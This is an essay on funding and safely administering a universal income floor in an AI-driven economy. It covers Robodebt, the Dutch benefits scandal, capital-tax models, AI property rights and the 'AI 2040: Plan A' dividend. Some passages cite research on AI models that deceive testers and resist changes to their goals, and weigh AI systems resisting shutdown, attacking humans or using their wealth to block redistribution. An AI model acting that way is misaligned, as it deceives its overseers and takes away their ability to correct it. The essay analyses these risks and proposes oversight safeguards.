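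The third job differs from the others because choosing a floor depends partly on how much people want to share, which greater intelligence doesn't settle. An AI system might still predict better than any official how a floor of $81,600 or $100,000 would affect investment.

The main proposals leave this decision to people. Under Sanders's bill, a human commission would vote the shares and Congress would set the payout. Korinek and Lockwood let human preferences determine the tax rate even in an economy where AI systems own all the capital. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes legal entities through which AI systems could do business, expects humans to keep the vote and the power to regulate AI.

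### Robodebt

Governments have automated parts of the first job for years, sometimes with terrible results. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes the method:

1. The government took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the period it covered.
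2. It compared the resulting fortnightly average with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits.
3. If the two differed, the person had to explain why.
4. If the explanation wasn't sufficient, the government recorded a debt. It could collect the money from future benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year gives $500 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported no income. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings, the system calculates an overpayment of $3,250, although she owes nothing.

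The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Its own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging, so it did not raise the legal problem. A tribunal then rejected the method in many individual cases, but officials kept using it on everyone else.

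Some people went without food or took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). A first settlement in 2021 paid A$112 million. A public inquiry later uncovered documents suggesting that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or didn't care. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, for which about 125,000 people have registered. Those who had money taken from them can choose a fixed A$1,750 without further evidence or apply for more by documenting their losses. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that payments for documented losses should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

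The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

A more capable AI system would not have prevented this by itself. The software did the calculation officials wanted, and that calculation was unlawful. A better system might have flagged that earnings vary from one fortnight to the next, but the government's lawyers had already raised that problem.

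### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software helped choose which childcare benefit applicants to investigate, but officials did most of the damage afterwards. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications by their risk of error, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications, often without knowing why they had scored so high.

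A family could lose its whole benefit for the year over a missing document or a small unpaid childcare fee, because officials treated the entitlement as all or nothing. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The authority wrongly labelled many parents as fraudsters and denied them affordable repayment plans. The model was only one cause, since officials had suspected many of these families after ordinary fraud investigations. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

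By the end of 2025, the authorities had assessed everyone who had registered as a possible victim, more than 69,000 people, according to a document published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The average compensation was about €40,400, according to government answers published by its upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026). Around 60% of recognised victims received the minimum of €30,000. Total compensation had passed €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 compensated parents.

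The Dutch benefits system has made more than 99.9% of its payments on time for many years, according to a letter to parliament from a junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2025). But every monthly payment is an advance, made before the final entitlement is settled, so a family can receive all its money on time and later have to pay it back. For someone who depends on a guaranteed minimum, being able to keep the money matters as much as receiving it.

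A universal floor would avoid most of these errors, since it doesn't require averaging incomes or checking childcare bills. The steward would still have to decide who is a resident and who qualifies for a disability supplement. In the example economy, a 1% error rate would give 1,000 of the 100,000 people with disabilities the wrong amount. Even if 99.9% of the monthly payments were on time, 12,000 a year would be late.

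### Present AI agents

Today's AI agents are not reliable enough to administer the guarantee alone. METR reported in November 2026 that public models can complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, but this measure requires a model to succeed only half the time. A payment system has to be right nearly every time, and ordinary software can already do this when the payment is a fixed sum.

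The AI system's honesty is a separate problem. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites experiments in which AI models deceived people when it served their goals, resisted attempts to change those goals, or behaved well only while researchers were testing them. Models don't necessarily behave this way in ordinary use, but a good test result is weak evidence of how a model will behave outside the test if it can recognise that it is being tested.

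For now, an AI system would be more useful for finding mistakes and helping people prepare appeals than for controlling the money. A dishonest system could do far more harm if it controlled the money, and it would be harder to catch.

### Harvesting capital that AI systems own

In the late stage of automation that Korinek and Lockwood describe, AI systems both produce and absorb most of the output. This could happen if a few owners already consume all they want and reinvest the rest, or if AI systems accumulate resources for purposes of their own. The same mathematics applies to an AI steward, a system that a government or nonprofit runs to manage assets for the public.

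In the first two cases, only a tax on the capital itself would reach most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare such a tax to harvesting from a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow and so less to take later.

Let K be the capital that AI systems hold for each person in the country. By the end of the year, the capital and its output are together worth A × K. The AI systems spend a fixed fraction of this on their own purposes and keep a fraction γ. The government takes a fraction τ of what they keep, so each person consumes

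c = τ × γ × A × K

and the capital left for the next year is

(1 − τ) × γ × A × K.

The model assumes that people value consumption by its logarithm, so a 10% increase is worth the same to someone rich as to someone poor. They also give each year's wellbeing only β times as much weight as the previous year's. Adding up all future years, the part of their wellbeing that depends on the tax rate is

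ln τ / (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)².

The first term rises with the tax because people get a larger share each year. The second falls because the capital grows more slowly. The total is highest when

τ = 1 − β.

If people give next year 96% as much weight as this year, the best tax rate is 4%. That rate doesn't depend on how productive the AI systems are or how much they spend on themselves.

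Suppose this capital is worth $5 million per person when the tax is due and would grow by 8% a year without the tax. The table shows the payment each person would receive.

| Tax rate | First payment | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50,000 | $191,000 | $1.42 million |
| 4% | $200,000 | $412,000 | $1.22 million |
| 8% | $400,000 | $352,000 | $290,000 |

The 1% tax pays less than the 4% tax for about 45 years, but it is the best rate in the model if people give next year 99% as much weight as this year. If the 1% tax began in year 20 of the example economy, the first payment would be $50,000, only 61% of the $81,600 that the basket costs that year. This can happen in the model because it has one representative person and no minimum standard of living. A government that guaranteed everyone the basket would have to set the tax at 1.6% or more at the start, however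 patient its citizens were.

The 4% rate doesn't guarantee stable payments either. If the capital grew by only 2% a year before tax, the payment would fall by about a third over 20 years. The 4% in the harvesting model measures people's impatience, unlike the 4% payout from a public wealth fund, which is meant to preserve the fund.

### Testing the model's assumptions

The tax rate's equality with the discount rate depends on utility being logarithmic. If people are less willing than this assumes to give up consumption now for more later, fast growth is a reason to tax more now, since people in the future will be richer anyway. In an example from Korinek and Lockwood, the discount rate is still 4%, but capital grows by 20% a year before tax and the best tax rate is about 11%. On $5 million of capital, that would pay about $550,000 instead of $200,000. Because the best rate varies this much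 with the assumptions, the model is more useful for explaining the trade-off than for setting a rate.

It also assumes that the AI systems spend the same fraction on themselves whatever the tax rate, and that they don't try to avoid the tax. In practice, they or their owners might disguise the capital or move it abroad. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI is hard to define for tax purposes, because it is intangible, built into many products and spread across countries. A charge on the resources AI uses would require meters that separate its use from everything else in a data centre. If officials could find only 30% of the capital, a 4% tax would raise $60,000 a person, which is less than the cost of the basket.

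Korinek and Lockwood suggest building on corporate income tax, which already applies to legal entities that aren't human. But companies can usually deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, which roughly exempts the normal return to capital. A harvesting tax would have to include that return in what it taxes.

The most serious doubt is whether humans could collect the tax at all. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) is less worried than Korinek and Lockwood about taxing capital in the late stage if humans are still in charge. He argues that discouraging some investment matters little in a very rich economy, and that taxing the owners could help people accept the system as legitimate. If humans aren't in charge, he asks why the AI systems would "allow" the tax.

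The model does not settle that question, because it assumes a government that can set and collect the tax. The model is most useful for an AI system that a public body runs and controls. Such a system would spend nothing on goals of its own, and the tax rate would become a payout rule under which the system pays out 4% of its resources each year and reinvests the rest.

Weinzierl also doubts that a large basic income is the best way to help people who lose their careers. He would consider subsidising work instead, including meaningful work that is unpaid today. Some people might prefer that, but someone would have to decide what counts as work and check who had done it. That would bring back the kind of assessment that went wrong in Australia and the Netherlands.

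### Would AI systems respect human claims?

One answer to Weinzierl's question is that AI systems might respect human law if it also protected them. Under current law, AI systems are property. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI company will want to switch off or retrain any system whose goals differ from its own. A capable system with such goals would have reason to resist, and each side might do best by attacking first. They illustrate this with a game whose payoffs are invented:

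| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | 5,000 for humans, 0 for the AI |
| **Humans do not attack** | 0 for humans, 5,000 for the AI | 3,000 each |

Both sides would be better off with peace than with war, but each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it.

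Salib and Goldstein propose making many small trades possible, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. AI systems would need rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 they could win in a surprise attack. Neither side then has a reason to break the peace unless it expects an attack, in which case it still does best to strike first.

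They say that if both sides cared less about later gains, they would just need more trades. With their numbers, this is true only if the value of each successive trade falls by less than 0.06%. If it falls by 0.1%, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, and attacking is still better. The 0.06% limit allows a discount rate of nearly 20% a year if the two sides trade every day, but less than 1% a year if they trade every month.

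Trade also requires people to have something to offer. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 for a tax return that she could do herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI system that is short of chips might hire people for the same reason, since people can work without using chips. But if it is short of energy, which people also need to live, it might do better to take the energy and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if human work loses all its value, or if an AI system becomes powerful enough to win a war while losing almost nothing.

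Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems would have a reason to respect human property even if they didn't need human work. If a group of them took everything that humans own, each would have to wonder whether it would be next. Guive compares this to the other American states seizing Alaska's wealth, which they could easily do, but only by destroying everyone's confidence in property. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly predicts that AI systems will value a shared legal order partly because it protects them from one another.

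Guive identifies several situations in which this would fail. A single dominant AI system would face no threat from others. Systems that could coordinate far better than people might not need the existing rules, or AI systems might agree on property rights that cover only themselves. Guive puts the probability of a sudden leap in AI software at 5% to 10% and expects AI systems to join the existing economy gradually.

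History gives some reason for doubt, since the United States took most Native American land without making settlers fear for their own farms. Guive replies that forcing out the Cherokee hurt the government by making other tribes less willing to trust American offers. That harm was real, but it didn't stop the government. People can evidently rob a clearly defined group without expecting to be next, and humans would be such a group in an economy run by AI.

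### Property rights are not a floor

Even a legal order that AI systems respected might protect only what people already own. It would then do nothing for someone with no assets, and an AI system that owned capital might treat a new tax to support her as theft. Giving everyone an inalienable share of land or capital before AI systems own much would probably be safer than relying on voters to introduce a tax later.

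Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that governments could tax and redistribute wealth that AI systems hold, as they do with human wealth. It also predicts that AI systems with rights would work harder and invent more. In its example, AI systems consume half of all resources, but humans still gain once the economy is more than twice as large as it would otherwise be. If rights raised growth from 10% to 15% a year, the economy would reach that point in about 16 years.

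A floor could be affordable despite the cost of waiting. If AI systems consumed half of the income in year 20 of the example economy, the other half would be worth six times the basket. The larger risk is that AI systems would use their wealth to stop the redistribution, by influencing elections or withholding resources that people need. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, and would deny them rights to privacy, to copy themselves and to improve their own abilities.

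These rules would help only while humans could enforce them. A reader replying to Dwarkesh's *Give AIs a stake in the future* objects that groups that lost all their economic power have rarely kept political power.

The AI system that administers the guarantee doesn't need property rights. A system with its own wealth shouldn't administer the guarantee, because it would have a financial interest in making it smaller.

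### Requirements for a safe administration

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal suggest six requirements:

1. The law states who receives the floor and how much, in terms that a person can check by hand. Before the software runs, lawyers outside the department confirm that it follows the law.
2. Anyone who is refused or paid less receives the reasons, including the facts and the arithmetic. A risk score is not a reason. The administrator has to prove an overpayment before collecting it.
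3. People can appeal to a human who has the power to order payment. If the appeal shows that a method is unlawful, the administrator stops using it on everyone.
4. An independent auditor with full access to the records checks a random sample of cases and publishes the results.
5. Payments continue until a dispute is over.
6. The steward can propose a change to the floor, but only people can adopt it.

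These safeguards are affordable. If 1% of people in the example economy appealed each year and each adjudicator could decide 200 cases a year, the country would need 50 adjudicators. If 10,000 people were in dispute at any time in year 20 and half turned out not to be entitled to the money, paying those 5,000 for the whole year would cost $408 million, or 0.5% of the total cost of the basket. Stopping all 10,000 payments would save that money but could leave 5,000 people who are entitled to the money with nothing to live on.

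If one payment in a thousand is wrong, an audit of 3,000 random cases has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. It could easily miss a fault that affected only a small group, such as recent arrivals, so the auditor should take extra samples of refusals, disability supplements and cases the software has marked as suspicious. A separate body should measure the price of the basket, because a steward that supplied its own statistics could cut the floor without changing the rule. Argentina's government, which published false inflation figures, could have cut a payment tied to them in this way.

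The rule on amendments also needs practical safeguards. If the steward writes the only forecasts, it can make an option look unaffordable, so legislators need a second set of estimates from people or systems it doesn't control. The steward shouldn't be able to change its own software or appoint its auditor.

People must be able to switch the steward off. Some experts fear that giving AI systems legal rights would make this unlawful, but *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already balances competing rights and that a fair procedure could still permit a shutdown. The practical obstacle may be greater, because no government will want to switch off a system if a million people would then go unpaid. A separate office should therefore keep a simple program that can repeat the previous month's payments. Under a flat universal floor, nearly everyone is owed about the same amount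 from month to month, so that program could make the payments for several months while people repaired or replaced the steward.

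## Testing a complete proposal: the Citizen's Dividend and space shares in "AI 2040: Plan A"

"AI 2040: Plan A" is a long scenario that includes a cash floor, funding for it and a way to divide up resources in space. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published it in July 2026 and described it in the announcement, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, holding it at the level of the best human experts from the mid-2030s and delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the group's Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like this happening at 5% to 20%.

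### How the Citizen's Dividend works

The money comes from a limit on the number of machines:

1. The countries in the deal move AI-run industry into special economic zones that all of them can inspect.
2. They let production of robots and computing hardware grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032, the US limit is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, a type of AI chip.
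3. Companies need permits for these machines and can trade them. Demand is so strong that a robot permit costs around $200,000.
4. The US government pays most of the permit fees to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend.
5. It also pays adults in other countries an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. China receives nothing because it has an AI boom of its own.

The limits and the permit price appear in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review that quotes the scenario. The payments appear in Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. The next table adds growth rates from the review, and employment figures from Rodriguez and Cox and from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*.

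| Year | What the scenario projects for the United States |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 62% of adults have jobs |
| 2032 | The dividend is $45,000 per adult |
| 2033 | Output is growing by just over 80% a year, and continues to do so through 2039 |
| 2035 | The dividend is $1 million, and AI does 85% of all labour |
| 2036–37 | 8% of Americans have jobs |
| 2040 | The dividend is $10 million, and superintelligence arrives |

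The 2032 figures are consistent. About 270 million American adults would receive $12 trillion, and 4 billion adults abroad would receive nearly $5 trillion if their $1,200 payments started in the same year. If companies bought permits for all 80 million robots that year, the fees would raise $16 trillion. Permits for computing hardware would then have to raise only about $1 trillion to cover the rest.

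The 2035 dividend is harder to explain. It would total $270 trillion, 22 times as much as in 2032, while an economy growing by 80% a year would expand less than sixfold over those three years. Even if US output had already reached $80 trillion by 2032, about two and a half times today's level, the dividend would equal 58% of output in 2035. The government would have to collect more than half of national income through permits, which would require machines to produce almost everything and still be very scarce.

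A smaller dividend could still be generous. The review's forecast is growth of 30% to 60% a year under the restrictions governments are likely to adopt. At 30%, a dividend that kept its 2032 share of output would reach about $370,000 by 2040.

### What a permit price captures

A permit is worth the difference between what one more robot would earn and what it costs to build. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 to build and, with the number of robots limited, would earn its owner $230,000 over its working life. Companies would then bid up to $200,000 for a permit to own one. Without the limit, they would keep building robots until competition pushed those earnings down to $30,000.

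The fee takes the extra profit that scarcity creates and leaves the builder enough to cover costs. It resembles Ricardo's rent, except that governments create the scarcity. The next table assumes that robots earn a total of $18.4 trillion over their lives, however many there are, and that the government pays out all the fees.

| Robots allowed | Lifetime earnings of each | Permit price | Total fees | Payment per adult |
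|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | $460,000 | $430,000 | $17.2 trillion | $63,700 |
| 80 million | $230,000 | $200,000 | $16.0 trillion | $59,300 |
| 320 million | $57,500 | $27,500 | $8.8 trillion | $32,600 |
| No limit (613 million built) | $30,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In this example, halving the number of robots raises the dividend, so a government that depends on permit fees has a financial reason to keep robots scarce. That scarcity also keeps the things robots make expensive.

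### The dividend against the four tests

The first dividend of $45,000 would be enough to buy the example economy's year 0 basket more than twice. It would still cover the basket if land prices rose sevenfold and other prices stayed the same. Children receive no dividend, but a single parent's dividend would also cover three young children, since the family would need about $38,000 on the British scale used earlier.

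The larger weakness is timing. *AI 2040: Plan A* predicts a big shock to employment around 2031 if governments do nothing, a year before the first payment. Adults outside the United States and China would get $1,200 a year, slightly above the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. That would transform the lives of the poorest people but wouldn't replace a wage in most countries. An American would get about 38 times as much at first, and 100 times as much in 2035.

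The scenario ties the dividend to computing hardware, Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). An ordinary price index would cut the payment as goods became cheaper. Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives different figures for the dividend, putting it at $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for deflation. That is a 64-fold rise in two years. Hardware growing fourfold a year would increase only 16-fold in that time, so the payment would have to grow much faster than the quantity of hardware.

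The fees that pay for the dividend may not grow even as fast as the hardware. In the robot example, increasing the number of robots from 80 million to 320 million cuts total fees by 45%. Unless demand for machines also grows quickly, the government will owe more than it collects.

**Backing.** Permit fees are a very large source of revenue, but only while the limit makes machines scarce. The review presumes that the restrictions end in 2040, the year the dividend is supposed to be $10 million. If they do, permits become worthless and the dividend has to be funded another way.

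Evasion would reduce the fees before then. Suppose companies pass off 20 million extra robots as ordinary machinery. They pay nothing for those robots, and the added competition lowers the permit price from $200,000 to $154,000, cutting total fees by 23%. The review expects disputes over what counts as a robot. Chips are easier to control, since most are in huge data centres, and *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of existing ones. Home computers and games consoles are a possible gap. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer hardware looked likely to double, the plan would either require permits for it or have the chips redesigned so that they can't train AI.

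Other countries' robot limits matter because companies can move their factories. If China allowed more robots relative to the size of its economy, its permits would be cheaper and companies would build there. According to the review, there is no obvious way to divide the total number of robots between countries. A limit per person would reduce China's present lead in robots, and the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has.

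A collapse of the deal would do the most damage. "AI 2040: Plan A" raises the concern that the extra hardware built under the deal would speed up a race to superintelligence. It therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new data centres and have reason to destroy its own. This may well be sensible for safety, but the data centres and the permit system also fund the dividend. People would lose that income during the same crisis, and by the late 2030s only 8% of Americans have jobs to fall back on.

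**Hard to take away.** In Reserve's *Buying Into the Singularity*, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of "Plan A", raises the possibility that a new president might reverse everything a predecessor did. The planned destruction of hardware is meant to address the danger of an AI race and wouldn't help someone whose dividend has stopped. Unless the country entrenched the dividend, Congress could spend the fees on something else, as Alaska's legislature has done with oil money.

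Around 2040 in the scenario, governments give the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers to AI systems that researchers have shown to be trustworthy, so that nobody can seize control by force. Elected politicians still make ordinary policy, though, and could lawfully cut the payment.

Trammell and Ho explain why some people want a firmer guarantee than taxpayers' willingness to enforce the rules on one another. Robot owners might likewise refuse to deal with any owner who didn't make yearly gifts to everyone else, and the payments would then last without any policy. Both arrangements could be stable, but the recipients would have little power to preserve either one.

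Adults abroad have the weakest claim. *Introducing Plan A* calls other countries' share of the benefits "a nice gesture", since the United States and China could enforce the deal without them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal lets the countries with the most bargaining power decide which AI training practices to ban, whereas a proper agreement would limit what powerful countries can do. The same objection applies to the payments abroad, because people who can't vote in American elections would rely on American goodwill to receive them. That makes their payments closer to charity than to a baseline entitlement.

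### Who gets the galaxies

In the epilogue, delegates with superintelligent assistants negotiate a treaty over everything that people could ever reach in space, and people receive claims they can sell. A reader in the discussion of *AI 2040* puts the average claim at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. According to Alexander, *AI 2040* keeps this material out of its main text for fear that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange.

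Universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, would apply to everyone wherever they settled. Readers pointed out that the bans don't cover brainwashing and suggested adding a right to leave. According to the supplement on space governance, even a superintelligent AI might need to think hard about where such bans should begin and end. The rights also don't give anyone a minimum amount of energy or land, because they only protect people from certain harms.

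"AI 2040: Plan A" also considers several other rules. Governments could make people wait before selling their claims, or reserve a tenth of all resources for people who had behaved altruistically. They could also release resources in stages, for example a tenth now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium.

As a rough calculation, if 20 billion galaxies are within reach and 8 billion people share them equally, each person gets two and a half. If people spent everything they own today, roughly $500 trillion, on these galaxies, each galaxy would cost $25,000, and a billionaire could buy 40,000.

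But many people might refuse to sell. The reader who estimated the size of the average claim also doubted that there would be enough money on Earth to tempt more than a small minority. The scenario's numbers support this for Americans. If wealth grew 200-fold during the 2030s, as "AI 2040: Plan A" predicts for the average person, and all of it were spent on claims, each claim would sell for about $12.5 million, or only 15 months of an American's dividend in 2040. In a country where adults still received a hundredth as much as Americans, the same price would equal 125 years of dividends. Ownership would therefore tend to pass from people in poorer countries to people in richer ones, even if everyone started with the same claim.

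The claims are almost useless as a floor on their own. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so anything produced there would take at least 2.5 million years to reach Earth. For a very long time, an owner could pay rent with such a claim only by selling it or borrowing against it.

### The objection to tradable claims

Critics object that letting people trade claims would make the wealth gap of the 2030s permanent. The epilogue accepts that the rich would end up with much more of space, and treats this as tolerable because even the poorest would be rich by today's standards. The critics reply that this comparison overlooks how much longer the rich could live. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so if minds can run on that energy, the owner of a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times longer than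 the owner of one.

They also expect bad effects long before anyone leaves the solar system. If people believe that whatever they own when superintelligence arrives will fix their position forever, they have strong reason to take reckless risks now and to oppose safety rules that might delay their gains. The supplement to "AI 2040: Plan A" also warns that people who expect bargaining power to decide how resources are divided will spend the crucial years competing for position.

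The first of the critics' two proposals is to make claims inalienable, so that owners could not sell them, use them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. Russia's vouchers are a warning against free sale. But a complete ban has an unusual drawback here, because a claim that nobody can sell may be worth nothing to its owner for millions of years. A person could reasonably want to exchange one of her galaxies for something she can use. Protecting part of each claim and letting people sell the rest would avoid the worst outcomes of both free sale and a complete ban.

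The second is to leave most of space unallocated. Governments would assign resources within 1,000 light-years now, and later generations would decide how to assign each further 1,000-light-year shell. If resources were spread evenly, the next shell would contain seven times as much as the first region, and the one after that 19 times as much, so an early mistake would affect only a tiny part of the total. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also favours delaying decisions about space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary.

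Waiting works only if nobody takes the resources in the meantime. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a brief lead in technology could make that lead permanent by seizing unowned resources in the solar system. Those resources include perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. To prevent this, Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests building international agreement that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already makes such seizures illegal.

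The "AI 2040: Plan A" team's main reply to questions like these is that superintelligent AI should mostly settle them. One author writes in the discussion that they described specific rules to make the scenario concrete, but that in practice people should hand most of these problems to AI by then. The same author concedes that making AI good enough at philosophy could be very difficult and that the team should have thought about it more. The author also doubts that voters would accept massive redistribution. Critics answer that making claims unsaleable or releasing resources later doesn't take anything from anyone. That is a good reply, although people with many claims would still resist a later round that favoured people without any.

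### People who multiply to gain shares

Later rounds create an incentive to have more descendants, or to make copies of oneself if that becomes possible. If a group of 1,000 people doubled every 25 years while the other 8 billion people kept their numbers steady, the group would have 16,000 members and a negligible share after a century. After a millennium it would have about a quadrillion members, and an equal division would give it more than 99.99% of whatever remained.

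One suggested fix is to count a person and all her copies as one claimant. This works for exact copies but not for children, who are separate people with their own interests. A government could fix the number of claims at the start and let families divide theirs among their descendants. Nobody would then gain by making copies or having more children, but a child with many siblings would inherit very little, much as younger Alaska Natives received no shares of their own. A guaranteed minimum for each new person, taken first from the parents' holdings, would be fairer to the child and still discourage people from having children just to claim more.

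### Would anyone respect the claims?

All of this assumes that property rights would survive superintelligence. *On Owning Galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to think that people will soon trade company shares for moons and galaxies. *Dos Capital* questions the expectation that private property would last forever at such a scale, since it isn't secure over long periods even on Earth.

A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* gives a reason it might last. AI companies already tell their models to serve users well and obey national law. If superintelligence arrives soon, developers may not have time to replace these instructions, so it could start out respecting existing law. This argument assumes the instructions would work on a system far more capable than the ones they were written for. Even if they did, the system would be obeying whatever law was in force at the time, which a legislature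 could change.

Distance also makes entitlements hard to enforce, because nobody on Earth could stop a theft in another galaxy, or punish it until millions of years later. The scenario's supplement suggests that every probe sent to settle another star should carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to prevent settlers from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that each inhabited system would need an enforcer that no one could challenge and that never failed. Such enforcement would make entitlements extremely hard to take away and mistakes in the original rules just as hard to correct.

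### How the readings of the proviso change the verdict

By Nozick's standard, Plan A gives people far more than they are owed. Nobody on Earth uses distant galaxies, so a person who takes one leaves others no worse off than they would be without ownership. The first arrivals could keep nearly everything they reached, as long as they didn't cut other people off from something those people needed. The permits would be harder to justify than the inequality, because they stop people from building machines with materials they already own. A follower of Nozick would want proof that unlimited robots endanger others, and wouldn't accept raising money for a dividend as a good enough reason.

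Steiner's reading reverses these judgements. Space is the clearest case of something that nobody made and nobody owns, so everyone, including people born later, should receive an equal share of its value. People may sell their shares at a fair price, but it is unacceptable to give everything away in one round or to reserve a tenth for the altruistic. The dividend fits this reading poorly, because most of a permit's price comes from a government limit rather than the value of land or minerals. To the extent that robots and data centres use scarce natural resources, people outside the United States are owed as much as Americans, but they receive only a small fraction of that amount.

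Otsuka's standard would also change the size of the shares. If some people needed more energy than others to have the same chance of a good life, equal shares would be unfair from the start, and a ban on selling them would preserve that unfairness.

Wendt's sufficiency reading is the most favourable to the plan. An American with $45,000 a year can pursue projects, and it doesn't matter that someone else owns 40,000 galaxies. Someone abroad with $1,200 and no job probably can't, so the system as a whole fails until the payments abroad are much larger. The critics' point about lifespans also makes "enough" difficult to define. People need only so much food and housing, but if more energy always lets people live longer, no number of years is obviously sufficient.

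For Mack, the shape of people's holdings matters more than their size. Someone could own a whole star system and still be trapped in it if a neighbour owned everything around it and refused to let her pass. The right to leave that readers proposed would prevent this only if it included a right of passage through other people's space.
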